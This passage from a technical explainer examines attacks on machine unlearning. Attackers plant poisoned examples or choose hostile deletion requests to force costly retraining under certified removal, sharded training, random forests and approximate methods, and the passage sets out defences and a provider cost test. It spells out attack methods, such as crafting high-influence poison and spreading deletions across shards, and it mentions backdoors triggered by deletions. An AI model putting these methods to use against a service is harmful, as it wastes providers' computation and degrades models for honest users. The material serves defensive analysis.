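A total change of 3.92, about the same as turning four pixels from black to white, cut the interval almost in half. Raising the limit to 39.2 produced most of the remaining reduction. Higher limits gained the attacker little, and with no effective limit the altered images no longer looked like digits. The interval was slightly longer at 784 than at 392, which must be due to chance or an imperfect search, because the larger limit allows every alteration that the smaller one does.

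The same total change to an image can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how it is spread across the pixels. Shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.05 adds up to 39.2, the standard ℓ₁ limit. The retraining interval was 82.2 when no pixel could change by more than 0.05, and 8.15 when the attacker could distribute the same total freely. Marchant and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's sensitivity to particular pixels, which an attacker can target only by making large changes in a few places. To screen images by their largest pixel change, a provider would need the original images, which it usually doesn't have.

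It is less certain whether a person would notice the altered images. Marchant and colleagues call the alterations imperceptible in their poster, but their paper describes no test in which people tried to pick out the poisoned images. They acknowledge that other researchers have criticised limits of this kind as a poor measure of what people see. Thirty-nine altered pixels scattered along the edge of a pen stroke might pass as untidy handwriting, but the same number in an empty corner would probably stand out. The question hardly applies to the activity data, because nobody can judge 561 processed sensor values by eye.

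### Attacking without the provider's data

The white-box attacker has information that almost no real user would have, so the threat depends heavily on how well the attack works without it. In their grey-box experiments, Marchant and colleagues withheld the training images, and the attacker crafted the poison from the dataset's separate test images instead. Losing access to the provider's data made practically no difference. The retrain interval was 19.0 on MNIST, compared with 18.5 with full access, and 7.88 on Binary-MNIST, compared with 8.15.

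A plausible reason is that logistic regression has only one best set of weights for a given dataset, and two large samples from the same source give similar weights. Poison that strongly influences one model therefore also influences the other. This is less true of deep networks, so the result may not carry over to them.

The test was also easy for the attacker. The creators of MNIST prepared the training and test images together, with the same cropping and centring. An outsider who wanted to attack a company's handwriting model would have to collect images elsewhere, perhaps from different writers or with different pens or scanners. Marchant and colleagues' definition of the grey-box setting includes substitute data from a similar source, but they tested only data from the same source. They also assumed the attacker knows that the provider uses logistic regression with certified removal.

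### What 500 poisoned deletions cost

The retrain interval covers only the time up to the first retraining. The provider also has to carry out every later retraining, and retraining changes the model the attacker crafted the poison for. Marchant and colleagues therefore ran a longer test with 500 poisoned examples and one deletion request for each, and measured the retrain frequency, the share of requests that trigger full retraining. On Binary-MNIST it rose from 0.656% with ordinary deletions to 7.69% with poisoned ones, or from about 3 retrainings in 500 requests to about 38.

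Suppose again that a full retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 fast updates. If a fraction f of the requests triggers retraining, the mean computation per request is 1 + 1,000f updates. On Binary-MNIST, that is 1 + 6.56, or about 7.6 updates, for ordinary deletions and 1 + 76.9, or about 78, for poisoned ones. The attack therefore makes deletion take about ten times as much computation. Certified removal under attack still takes only about a thirteenth of the 1,000 updates per request that a provider would need if it retrained every time.

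| Dataset | Retrain frequency, clean → poisoned | Mean cost in updates, clean → poisoned | Increase | Always retraining costs, compared with poisoned deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.27% → 4.43% | 13.7 → 45.3 | 3.3 times | 22 times as much |
| Binary-MNIST | 0.656% → 7.69% | 7.6 → 77.9 | 10 times | 13 times as much |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.778% → 2.18% | 8.8 → 22.8 | 2.6 times | 44 times as much |
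| Human activity | 2.37% → 9.37% | 24.7 → 94.7 | 3.8 times | 11 times as much |

On Binary-MNIST, poisoned data cuts the speedup over constant retraining from about 132 times to 13, a loss of nine tenths. The provider still avoids 92% of the computation that constant retraining would take, compared with 99% before. The loss is serious for a company that has bought just enough computing capacity for ordinary deletions, but not a concern for one with enough to retrain every time.

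The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption that retraining takes 1,000 updates. If retraining took only 100, the attack would raise the mean number of updates from 1.7 to 8.7, about five times as many, and constant retraining would take between 11 and 12 times as many as poisoned deletion. If retraining took 10,000 updates, the attack would raise the mean almost twelvefold, and constant retraining would still take 13 times as many updates as poisoned deletion. However many updates retraining takes, the ratio of constant retraining to poisoned deletion can't exceed 1/f, which is 13 for a retrain frequency f of 7.69%.

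These averages apply when every request is hostile. Suppose instead that one request in ten concerns a poisoned example. If each deletion contributes as much to β as it did in the separate tests, the retrain frequency would be about 0.9 × 0.656% + 0.1 × 7.69%, or 1.36%. The mean work per request would then equal about 14.6 updates, roughly twice the ordinary figure. The 500 poisoned examples caused about 35 more retrainings than 500 ordinary ones would have, so each extra retraining took about 14 poisoned examples. A poisoned example can do no more harm once the provider has deleted it, so continuing the attack would mean planting new data and waiting for the provider to train on it.

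Retraining was less frequent in the long test than expected from the first retrain interval. An average of 8.15 fast updates before each retraining would mean retraining on about one in nine requests, or 10.9%, but the measured frequency was 7.69%. The larger number of poisoned images may account for much of the gap. With 500 in the training data instead of 20, the model fits them better, and removing any one changes it less. Marchant and colleagues also found that retraining became moderately more frequent as the deletions went on. They had crafted the images against a model trained only on clean data, which the provider's model came to resemble as the poisoned images were deleted.

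Ignoring the poison's effect on the model began as a shortcut, but in the long test it even seemed to help the attacker. With the influence norm, the retrain frequency was 7.69% when the attacker ignored the effect and 5.07% when the attacker accounted for it, which also took seven times as long. The drift of the provider's model towards the clean one might explain this. If so, the other two cost formulas should show the same pattern, but for them the choice changed the frequency by less than 0.2 percentage points.

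The longer attack was easier to notice. Marchant and colleagues write that the poisoned share was always below 1% of the training data, and they list the 500 examples as 0.83% on their poster. That is correct for full MNIST, which has 60,000 images, but 500 images are 4.2% of the training data in Binary-MNIST. Initial accuracy there fell from 95.5% to 94.7%. A provider might or might not notice that drop, but the claim that accuracy barely changed applies to the experiments with 20 to 50 poisoned examples. To reproduce the long-run figure, an attacker would also need to control about one training image in 24, compared with one in 600 for the attack with 20 examples.

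### What remains untested

All of these results concern one unlearning method, one type of model and datasets of at most 60,000 examples. The provider in the experiments took no countermeasures and trained once on a fixed dataset, whereas many real services keep adding new data. It also deleted examples one by one. Guo and colleagues' method can remove a group of examples in a single step, and the attacker's cost formulas describe that case, but Marchant and colleagues didn't test the attack on group deletions. They counted retrainings but didn't measure the time or money the provider spent, so the thousandfold cost ratio in the calculation above comes from Guo and colleagues' separate experiments.

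No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The attack can be hard to find in surveys. Shafi K. P. and colleagues, for example, list it among backdoor attacks, although it involves no trigger and no target label.

Later researchers have mostly used deletion requests to damage a model's predictions. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes misclassification as the main aim of current attacks. In the paper's own attack, a user plants groups of examples whose removal will push the model's parameters in known directions, and later requests whichever deletions move the model towards a chosen error. The attack is "efficient" for the attacker, who can use one set of planted examples for several targets. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) applies a related idea to graph neural networks, which learn from data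 about connected items such as the members of a social network. The attacker tries to keep the model accurate until the deletions and make it fail afterwards. Like the slow-down attack, both attacks use planted data that stays harmless until someone requests its removal, but neither is designed to increase the computation needed for the removal.

A result about ordinary users may matter more for estimates of how much computation unlearning takes. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out that researchers often test unlearning on randomly chosen examples, although real people don't request deletion at random. People may react to earlier changes in the model or coordinate with others, as when the members of an authors' guild vote to withdraw their books together. In image classification experiments, Cianfarani and Cohen altered no data but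 chose deletions by each example's estimated value to the model, and these harmed accuracy clearly more than random deletions did.

They measured accuracy, not computation, but the two may well be connected. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that some clean examples have a naturally large influence, and deleting an influential example uses up more of the allowance under certified removal. An attacker who can't alter any data might still slow down deletion by finding such examples and persuading their owners to withdraw them. Deletion could also slow down without an attacker if people with unusual data were more likely to request it. In that case, the clean intervals in the experiments, such as 132 for Binary-MNIST, would be too optimistic for normal operation, and part of the gap between clean and poisoned deletion would disappear.

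*IDSISA* (2026) provides the nearest recent evidence on how much retraining deletion requests can trigger. It tests a method that divides the training data into ten shards and normally retrains only the affected ones. In a hostile sequence of eight deletion requests, each aimed at particular classes, two forced the provider to retrain all ten shards, and three others caused smaller chains of retraining. The test used unaltered data, so the choice and order of the requests were enough to force full retraining.

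## How other unlearning methods behave under hostile deletions

Marchant and colleagues attacked linear models with crafted training data, which requires access before training. A hostile user who controls enough deletion requests can instead leave the data as it is and choose which ordinary examples to delete, and in what order. All the tests below used ordinary data, so they measure the effect of these choices but don't show whether crafted data would have a larger effect.

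### Sharded training

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) is an exact unlearning method from Bourtoule and colleagues. The provider divides the training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each one alone. To classify an image, the provider takes the most common label among the models' predictions. Each record is in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one model. With 20 equal shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

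Slices save a little more. The provider divides each shard into R slices, trains on the first, saves the parameters, adds the second slice, trains on both, and so on. To delete a record from slice r, it reloads the parameters saved just before that slice joined and repeats the rest. If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, the provider repeats this share of the shard's training:

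1 − r(r − 1)/(R(R + 1)).

With 50 slices, deleting a record from the last slice requires repeating 4% of the shard's training, while deleting one from the first requires repeating all of it. The average is 67%.

Retraining time depends on a record's position, not its content. Bourtoule and colleagues timed training on three datasets and found that it grew in proportion to the number of examples. An attacker therefore gains nothing by altering pixels if training always makes a fixed number of passes. If the provider also handles requests one at a time, each request retrains one shard wherever the record is. The attacker can then only target records in early slices, which raises retraining time to at most 1.5 times the average.

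An attacker can add more work when the provider handles deletion requests in batches. The provider retrains each affected shard once per batch, however many of its records are deleted, so an attacker can force more retraining by spreading the requests across shards. With 20 shards and 20 requests, a randomly placed record misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so all 20 miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. On average, the batch therefore affects 64% of the shards, or 12.8. If the attacker deletes one record from each shard, the provider has to retrain all 20, about 1.6 times as many.

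| Requests in the batch | Shards retrained, random placement | Shards retrained, hostile spreading | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 8.0 | 10 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 12.8 | 20 | 1.6 times |
| 60 | 19.1 | 20 | 1.05 times |

The increase is greatest when there are as many requests as shards, but it never exceeds a factor of 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, however many shards the provider uses. An attacker who also hits the first slice of every shard can roughly double the retraining work, because the provider then carries out 20 complete shard trainings, compared with the equivalent of about 9.6 for a random batch. Those 20 trainings amount to full retraining, which is the most the attack can force.

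This ceiling is low partly because SISA saves much less time than a fast update does. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speedup of 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Sharding stopped saving time once a batch had about three times as many requests as there were shards. Adding shards to compensate can reduce accuracy, which fell by more than five percentage points on simple tasks once there were more than 20 shards.

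These measurements used requests spread uniformly at random. Bourtoule and colleagues call this the "worst case", meaning that the provider can't predict who will ask for deletion. They didn't test requests aimed at particular shards. To aim requests this way, an attacker has to know which shard holds which record. If the assignment is random and secret, the attacker's own records are scattered like everyone else's. A predictable assignment is riskier. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting the users most likely to leave into small shards, which saves computation if the forecast is right. A hostile user whom the provider had judged likely to stay would be in a large shard, and each of that user's deletions would take more computation than planned.

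Published predictions may also reveal something about which records are in which shard, and the deletion guarantee itself can then fail. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the random choices made in training. Suppose users work out from a model's answers which records are in shard 3, and delete only those. Shard 3 ends up nearly empty, which would hardly ever happen if the provider divided the remaining data afresh. The surviving models then no longer have the distribution that retraining from scratch would give. Gupta and colleagues' attack, which wasn't meant to raise the provider's costs, broke the guarantee on three image datasets, again with ordinary data, and a small amount of added noise stopped it.

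According to Gupta and colleagues, methods that are deterministic, or that draw their randomness after the deletion request, don't have this weakness. They include Guo and colleagues' certified removal in this group. That classification fits a method that adds noise to a finished model better than it fits the version described earlier, in which the provider draws the random vector b before training.

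### Shards that teach one another

Isolation limits the damage from a deletion, but it lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. *IDSISA*, a preprint, gives up some isolation to recover accuracy. It tries to group records into the same few shards if users are likely to delete them together. A model that needs retraining learns partly from its own shard's labels and partly from the averaged predictions of models whose shards the deletion request didn't affect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes after a deletion was 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for plain SISA.

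The teaching creates dependencies between shards. Suppose model 7 helps to retrain model 2, and a user later deletes a record from shard 7. Both models then need retraining, because model 2 learned from predictions that the record had influenced. If model 2 has since taught model 5, model 5 needs retraining too. The provider therefore keeps a graph with an arrow from each teacher to its pupils. After a deletion request, it retrains the models for all shards that hold deleted data, along with any models reachable from those by following the arrows. Only models outside this set may teach. If none are left, the provider retrains everything without teachers, which also clears the graph.

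Appendix I of the preprint reports two sequences of requests to delete ordinary CIFAR-10 images split into ten shards. The first had ten requests and alternated between deletions concentrated in particular classes and deletions spread evenly over the data. It produced no cascades, because each evenly spread request touched nearly every shard and so removed the dependencies that had built up. The second had eight class-based deletions in a row, without any periodic refresh of the shards.

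| Request | Shards holding deleted data | Shards retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 48 | 61 |

Although two of the five cascades reached all ten shards, together the five added only 13 shard retrainings to the 48 that the deletions already required, an increase of 27%. The total of 61 was still 19 fewer than the provider would have needed to retrain every shard each time.

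A determined attacker could probably slow unlearning further. The deletion sequence followed a fixed pattern, and nobody searched for the next request that would require the most computation. Someone who knew the graph could delete from whichever shard had been used to train the most others.

The log is also inconsistent, because it lists no dependencies in the graph after the first request, but the second request caused a cascade, which by the method's definition requires at least one. The code isn't public yet, so these counts need checking before anyone relies on them.

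Refreshing all the shards periodically would clear the dependencies, but it is slow. By the preprint's estimate, refreshing after every five requests adds about 12 minutes to each request, while the method saves only about 5.5 minutes per request compared with plain SISA.

### Random forests

In a random forest, the content of a deleted record does affect how much computation the deletion takes. A forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each node of a tree tests one feature of a record and sends the record left or right, until it reaches a leaf with a prediction. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2021) introduced DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, which delete records exactly.

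A node normally picks the question that separates the labels best. One measure of this is the Gini index. Each of the two groups gets a score of one minus the sum of its squared label shares, and the index is the average of the two scores, weighted by group size. A lower index means better separation. For example, 11 of a lender's customers, 5 of whom defaulted on a loan, might reach a node that has two candidate questions.

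- "Has this customer missed a payment before?" puts 4 defaulters in the "yes" group, and 1 defaulter and 6 others in the "no" group. The index is 7/11 × (1 − 1/49 − 36/49), or 0.156.
- "Is this customer's income below 20,000?" puts 5 defaulters and 1 other customer in the "yes" group, and 5 others in the "no" group. The index is 6/11 × (1 − 25/36 − 1/36), or 0.152.

The node splits customers by income. Then the only defaulter who had never missed a payment requests deletion. Splitting by missed payments now separates the remaining ten customers perfectly, with an index of 0, while the index for income rises to 0.160. A tree trained without this customer would therefore split by missed payments, which sends different customers down each branch. Every node below was built for the wrong group of customers, so the whole subtree must be discarded.

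Deleting one of the other four defaulters would have left income ahead, at 0.160 against 0.171, and the tree would have needed only some new counts. DaRE stores these counts for a sample of candidate questions at each node. It can therefore recalculate the scores without rereading the data, and it rebuilds a subtree only when a different question wins. (It sometimes also has to draw new candidate questions, which means rereading the records at that node.)

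Nodes near the top of a tree hold the most records and take the most computation to rebuild. One version of DaRE therefore fills the upper layers with random questions, which stay in place until one of their branches is empty. This speeds up deletion but reduces accuracy somewhat, and the provider sets how much extra error it will tolerate.

Brophy and Lowd simulated hostile deletion with an adversary called "worst-of-1000". For each request, it draws 1,000 records at random, works out how much retraining each deletion would cause, and deletes the record that would cause the most. They compared this with random deletion on 14 datasets and counted how many deletions DaRE completed in the time one full retraining takes. The table gives geometric means.

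| Version of DaRE | Random deletion | Worst-of-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| No random questions | 257 | 52 |
| Random questions, 0.1% error tolerance | 366 | 79 |
| Random questions, 1% error tolerance | 1,272 | 263 |

Deletion took about five times as long in every version when an adversary chose what to delete. Random questions sped up both ordinary and hostile deletions but did not reduce this relative slowdown. Still, a provider that accepts the 1% tolerance deletes about as fast under attack as a provider without random questions does in ordinary use.

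Speedups varied widely around the averages. On the least favourable dataset, the version without random questions was only 6 times as fast as retraining under random deletion, so the adversary had little speedup to remove. Under attack, it was 5 times as fast.

This adversary can inspect the whole forest and delete anybody's record, which makes it far stronger than a real user, but it is still weak in one way because it can't plant records in the training data. Brophy and Lowd argue that the split at the root of a tree will rarely change, since the best question usually beats the second best by more than one record can overturn. Their argument applies to ordinary data. An attacker who contributed records before training could try to make two questions at the root score almost equally, then request the deletion that changes which one wins. If that worked in every tree at once, one deletion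 would take as much computation as full retraining. This would be hard to arrange because each tree considers a different random selection of features, but the worst-of-1000 results don't rule it out.

### Approximate methods that take longer than retraining

Some approximate methods are slow even without an attacker. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, timed two of them on random deletions of 5% to 30% of the training data. Fisher unlearning adds noise to each parameter, scaled by an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to it. Influence unlearning approximates the inverse Hessian iteratively and takes a step like the fast update in certified removal, but without a running error bound.

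Fisher unlearning of 20% of MNIST took 495 seconds, while full retraining took 102 to 154. Removing 5% of AFHQ, a set of animal photographs, took 695 seconds, compared with 510 for training the original model. Each update handles one group of deleted examples, called a forget batch. Jasiorski and colleagues blame the slow runs on forget batches that were "too small", but don't give their sizes. They left out the results for influence unlearning on AFHQ because it was slower than retraining at every reasonable batch size.

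Batch sizes are reported for influence unlearning on CIFAR-10. In three of the runs that deleted 10% of the data, only the forget batch differed.

| Images per forget batch | Time (seconds) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 86.0% |
| 256 | 419 | 80.3% |
| 128 | 1,055 | 84.2% |

All three runs were faster than retraining, which took 1,539 seconds. But halving the batch size doubles the number of updates, and if the time kept rising at this rate, batches of 64 would take longer than retraining. The provider normally chooses the batch size, but one that promises immediate deletion gives up that choice. A hostile user could then keep the batches small by spacing out the requests.

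### Fixed running times and what they risk

The amount of computation a deletion takes can't depend on the deleted data if the method always performs the same operations. Closed-form methods do this for a few simple models. The courier firm that averaged four delivery reports could store their sum, 76, and their count, 4. To delete the report of 40 minutes, it would subtract 40 from the sum and 1 from the count, then divide 36 by 3. A report of 4,000 minutes would take the same three operations. Linear regression works similarly, with a matrix and a vector of sums in place of the single sum. The amount of computation depends on the number of features, not their values. The result is also exact, so no error builds up that could trigger retraining.

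Fixed-iteration methods extend the idea to models without a closed-form solution. After each request, the provider runs a fixed number of training steps on the retain set, then adds noise to hide the remaining error. If the objective is convex and well behaved, each step shrinks the distance to the retrained model by at least a known factor, so the provider can calculate in advance how many steps are enough for the worst possible deletion.

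For the digit classifier, the earlier calculation showed that one deletion can move the weights by at most about 0.083. Suppose, for illustration, that each step halves the distance and that the noise can hide a remaining distance of 0.001. Seven steps are then enough for any example, poisoned or not. An ordinary deletion that moves the weights by 0.005 would need only three. A provider that always runs seven steps therefore does more than twice the necessary work on most requests, but nobody can force it to do more.

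Neel and colleagues' notion of "strong" unlearning requires something close to this. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the notion concerns speed over a whole series of requests. It requires that the time per deletion not rise steeply as the series goes on, but not that the first deletion be fast.

A provider that sets the number of steps by testing ordinary deletions loses the protection of the worst-case calculation. In the same example, it would choose three steps. A poisoned training point that moved the weights by 0.08 would still leave a distance of 0.01 after three halvings, ten times what the noise can hide. The deletion would finish on time but leave some of that point's influence in the model.

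The model can also lose accuracy, as Jasiorski and colleagues found when they deleted 25 MNIST images by influence unlearning with a fixed number of iterations. When all 25 were ordinary images of the digit 7, accuracy afterwards averaged 90.9%. When they instead deleted the 25 images with the worst logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes its answer, average accuracy fell to 10.9%. That is about the level of guessing, although accuracy varied widely over five runs. The update took 30 seconds in both cases. A model retrained without the deleted images reached 98.7%, so the damage came from the approximate update rather than the loss of the images.

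Repairing that damage also takes computation. After the ordinary deletion, one more pass through the remaining data, with some replacement images added, restored accuracy to 99.0%. After the hostile deletion, five passes, half as many as in the original training, raised it to 92.7% at best. The attack didn't lengthen the 30-second update, but it made the repair at least five times as long.

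## Measuring and limiting the cost of hostile deletions

A provider can measure how much computation a hostile deletion would take by attacking a copy of its own system. It can't rely on published results for this figure, because the figure depends on the model, the data and the settings. Using a copy means the provider doesn't have to remove the planted examples from its live model afterward.

### A test of deletion cost

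1. Record the settings (for certified removal ε, δ, λ and σ), the hardware and the time that one full retraining takes.
2. Delete ordinary examples one at a time. For each request, log the running time, the amount added to β and whether the system retrained. If there are records of past requests, replay some of them too, because real users don't leave at random.
3. Restore the starting model and delete influential examples that nobody has altered. Calculate the length of the deletion step, ‖Δθ‖, for each training example and start with the longest. This imitates an attacker who can't alter data, or an unlucky run of honest requests.
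4. Plant poisoned examples, train the copy on them and delete them one at a time. The influence norm with a fixed model is a sensible default for crafting them, and Marchant and colleagues have published their code.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same requests grouped into batches.

The random term in training affects every run, so the provider should average many runs. It should also plant enough poison to last until the first retraining. Marchant and colleagues needed 1 to 600 images for this, depending on the settings.

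The report should give four results for each kind of example: the retrain interval, the retrain frequency, the total computation for the whole sequence and the time taken by the slowest request. Under certified removal, the slowest request takes one fast update plus one full retraining, and ordinary users occasionally trigger it too. An attack makes such requests more frequent but not slower. In a random forest, by contrast, an attacker can make the slowest request much slower by choosing which record to delete.

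Two settings can rank differently by interval and by frequency. With σ = 1, Marchant and colleagues' attack cut the interval to 0 at λ = 0.0001 and to 0.22 at λ = 0.001, so the smaller λ looks slightly worse by that measure. But over 500 poisoned deletions, the smaller λ led to retraining on 37.8% of requests and the larger one on 53.6%.

### What regularisation and noise buy

Stronger regularisation (a larger λ) makes the model depend less on any one example. A larger σ raises the trigger value in proportion, so the provider can tolerate more accumulated error. Marchant and colleagues tried eight combinations on Binary-MNIST. The accuracies below are for models without poison, and each arrow goes from the result for ordinary deletions to the result for poisoned ones.

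| σ | λ | Accuracy | Retrain interval | Retrain frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.58 → 0.07 | 21.7% → 27.4% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 → 0 | 16.3% → 37.8% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 → 0.22 | 5.65% → 53.6% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 → 48.4 | 0.404% → 1.88% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 → 0 | 100% → 100% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 → 0.27 | 9.67% → 26.8% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 → 8.15 | 0.656% → 7.69% |
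| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 → 512 | 0% → 0.132% |

A provider that tuned its model for accuracy alone would have chosen σ = 1 with λ = 0.0001, the most accurate setting. The poisoned interval at that setting is zero. Marchant and colleagues planted a single altered image, and deleting it triggered retraining every time.

At σ = 10, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 lengthens the poisoned interval from 8.15 to 512. If a retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 fast updates, the average poisoned deletion then takes as much as about 2.3 updates instead of 78. However, accuracy falls from 95.4% to 92.6%, or to 92.0% with the poison in place. Even if no one attacks, the share of misread digits rises from 4.6% to 7.4% for all users.

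Stronger regularisation also puts a calculable limit on how often hostile deletions can force retraining. At λ = 0.001, the worst deletion could add about 8 to β, far above the retraining trigger of 2.28. Ten times the regularisation makes the longest step about ten times shorter and the largest increase in β a hundred times smaller, roughly 0.08. The provider can then count on about 28 fast updates between retrainings, however someone crafts the data.

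More noise helps only if the regularisation is strong enough. At λ = 0.01, raising σ from 1 to 10 lengthened the poisoned interval about tenfold without reducing clean accuracy. At λ = 0.00001, the same change reduced accuracy by more than four points and made every deletion trigger retraining, even without an attack. The random term probably pushed the weights far in directions that the data and the weak regularisation hardly constrained.

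The figures for σ = 10 and λ = 0.01 are the least certain because a sequence of 500 requests is shorter than either interval, so most runs would have ended without any retraining. To measure reliably how often retraining occurs, an operator would need to process several times as many requests as the longest interval, if necessary by planting fresh poison after each round.

### Screening examples before training

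Anomaly filters keep unusual examples out of the training data. They have to work before training, because a provider can't refuse an erasure request just because the data looks suspicious. Marchant and colleagues doubt that such filters would catch their poisoned examples, since small alterations to genuine examples are known to be hard to detect.

Even a good filter would remove more clean images than poisoned ones. Suppose it catches 80% of poisoned images and wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones. From 12,000 images, 20 of them poisoned, it would remove 16 poisoned images and about 120 clean ones. The attacker could still get about 20 poisoned images through by planting 100 instead of 20.

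Filtering deletion requests is even less effective when the requests concern genuine data. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack that uses clean deletions to activate a backdoor, and its authors believe but do not prove that no defence can fully prevent such attacks. The attack isn't meant to increase computation, but as in a slow-down attack that uses unaltered, influential examples, the requests contain nothing abnormal to detect.

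A provider can set an influence limit without judging anyone's intent. It estimates how much each example would add to β and leaves out any above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and a trigger of 2.28, the provider could make 45 fast updates before retraining, compared with about 8 under the original attack. The estimates change with the model, so the provider would have to recalculate them after each retraining.

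However, some honest examples also have a large influence, as Marchant and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who writes an unusual 3 may contribute one of the few images that could teach the model to read such a 3. If the provider excludes it, the model will probably work less well for people with similar handwriting. The cost test can show how serious this problem is. If the unaltered examples in step 3 add nearly as much to β as the poison in step 4, no threshold will separate them.

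*FedMUA* (2025) proposes limiting the influence of suspicious updates at the moment of deletion in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. The server treats gradient updates above the upper quartile as malicious and multiplies them by a fixed factor, such as 0.1 or 0.5. But about a quarter of updates lie above the upper quartile even when every request is honest, and shrinking an honest update could leave some of the deleted data's influence in the model. The defence targets requests designed to cause a wrong prediction, so it provides no evidence about requests designed to waste computation.

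### More data and fewer accounts

A larger training set makes a model less sensitive to each example, and unlike stronger regularisation it doesn't normally reduce accuracy. But with λ = 0.001 and σ = 10, the provider would need about 42,000 examples to be sure that one worst-case deletion wouldn't trigger retraining. Beyond that point, doubling the data halves the largest possible increment, so an attacker needs twice as many deletions to trigger each retraining. Each retraining also takes about twice as long, so the attacker causes about as much computation per deletion as before, although the provider still saves more relative to retraining after every deletion.

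Limits on each account restrict how many examples one person can supply. If each account can contribute five images, an attacker needs 100 accounts to plant the 500 poisoned images in the long test. Marchant and colleagues note that an attacker could create fake accounts, but they don't estimate how many a real service would let through. Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but they also require collecting more personal data from everyone. The limit should apply to contributions, because a cap on deletions would also obstruct honest users who want all their data removed.

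### Batching

If the provider processes deletion requests in batches, each batch causes at most one full retraining. The 500 poisoned deletions on Binary-MNIST caused about 38 retrainings when processed one at a time. In ten batches of 50, they could cause at most ten, and in five batches of 100, at most five.

Under certified removal, deleting examples in small batches can make retraining more frequent. Suppose three poisoned examples would each add 0.28 to β if deleted alone, and all three move the weights in the same direction. Deleting them separately adds 0.84. Deleting them together makes the step three times as long as a single deletion would, and the increment nine times as large, or 2.52, which exceeds the retraining trigger of 2.28. The provider would then retrain on every third request instead of about every ninth.

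A provider can avoid this by applying the updates within a batch one at a time. If β crosses the trigger, the provider removes the whole batch from the training data and retrains once. It then retrains at most once per batch and no more often than it would with single requests.

Batching also shortens the wait for predictions if the service holds incoming queries while it retrains. *ERASER* (2023) derives the average wait under sharded training when the provider handles each deletion immediately. For n deletion requests spread evenly over a period T, each needing a retraining time r, the average wait is

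nr²/(2T),

provided that each retraining finishes before the next request arrives. Ten one-hour retrainings in 24 hours delay the average prediction by 12.5 minutes, while a single one-hour retraining delays it by 1.25 minutes. Because r is squared, an attack that doubled the length of each retraining would quadruple the wait.

With batching, data stays in the model for longer after someone asks to delete it. If ten requests arrive each day, a batch of 50 takes five days to fill, and on a service with few requests it might take months. The provider therefore needs a maximum waiting time as well as a batch size.

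European law leaves some room for batching deletions. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days, and the CNIL allows periodic retraining as long as each person gets a reply within a month, or three in complex cases. Weekly batches would leave time to retrain and confirm each deletion within a month, while a monthly schedule would leave almost none. A provider shouldn't count on the extension for routine requests.

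### Protections proposed in 2025 and 2026

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) combines a form of batching with a rate limit for federated learning. It relies on a separate detector to identify malicious clients, and the server then removes their influence.

1. It averages the models from the benign clients and, separately, those from the malicious clients.
2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages and multiplies the result by the weight's value in the global model.
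3. In each fully connected or convolutional layer, it selects the weights with the highest scores and sets them to zero in the benign average. About 10% of weights is typical when clients have similar data, and about 5% when their data differ.
4. The remaining clients train the pruned model for a few more rounds to restore its accuracy.

The rate limit sets a minimum number of training rounds between two such operations, for instance ten. If the detector finds more malicious clients in the meantime, the server waits and removes their influence in one step. Clients can't start the procedure themselves, so the limit doesn't restrict users' erasure requests. A provider that applied the limit to those requests would face the same delay as with any other batch.

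Romandini and colleagues tested the removal against crafted data. Up to 9 of the 20 clients were malicious, either using deliberately wrong labels or planting backdoors. In the backdoor tests, accuracy on the malicious data fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set dropped by at most two points. Recovery took one to four rounds across all the attacks, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining.

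The paper doesn't test the rate limit in the same way. It presents resistance to denial of service as a theorem, but the proof is only the observation that the rate limit exists, and no experiment includes an attacker who keeps provoking removals. In its other results, recovery took two to five rounds when the detector wrongly flagged an honest client. This suggests that if the limit allows one removal every ten rounds, an attacker who provoked one at every opportunity could keep the system in recovery for between a fifth and half of the time. The limit could also leave malicious influence in the model for up to ten rounds before the server was allowed to remove it.

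Other recent proposals protect accuracy under heavy deletion rather than limit computation. Jasiorski and colleagues suggest "healing", in which the provider keeps a reserve of examples out of training. When a user deletes an example, the provider trains the model on the most similar one in the reserve, if any is close enough, and removes it from the reserve. This adds computation to deletions, and an attacker with enough requests can exhaust the reserve. The tests of hostile deletions used existing images chosen for their extreme scores, not crafted data.

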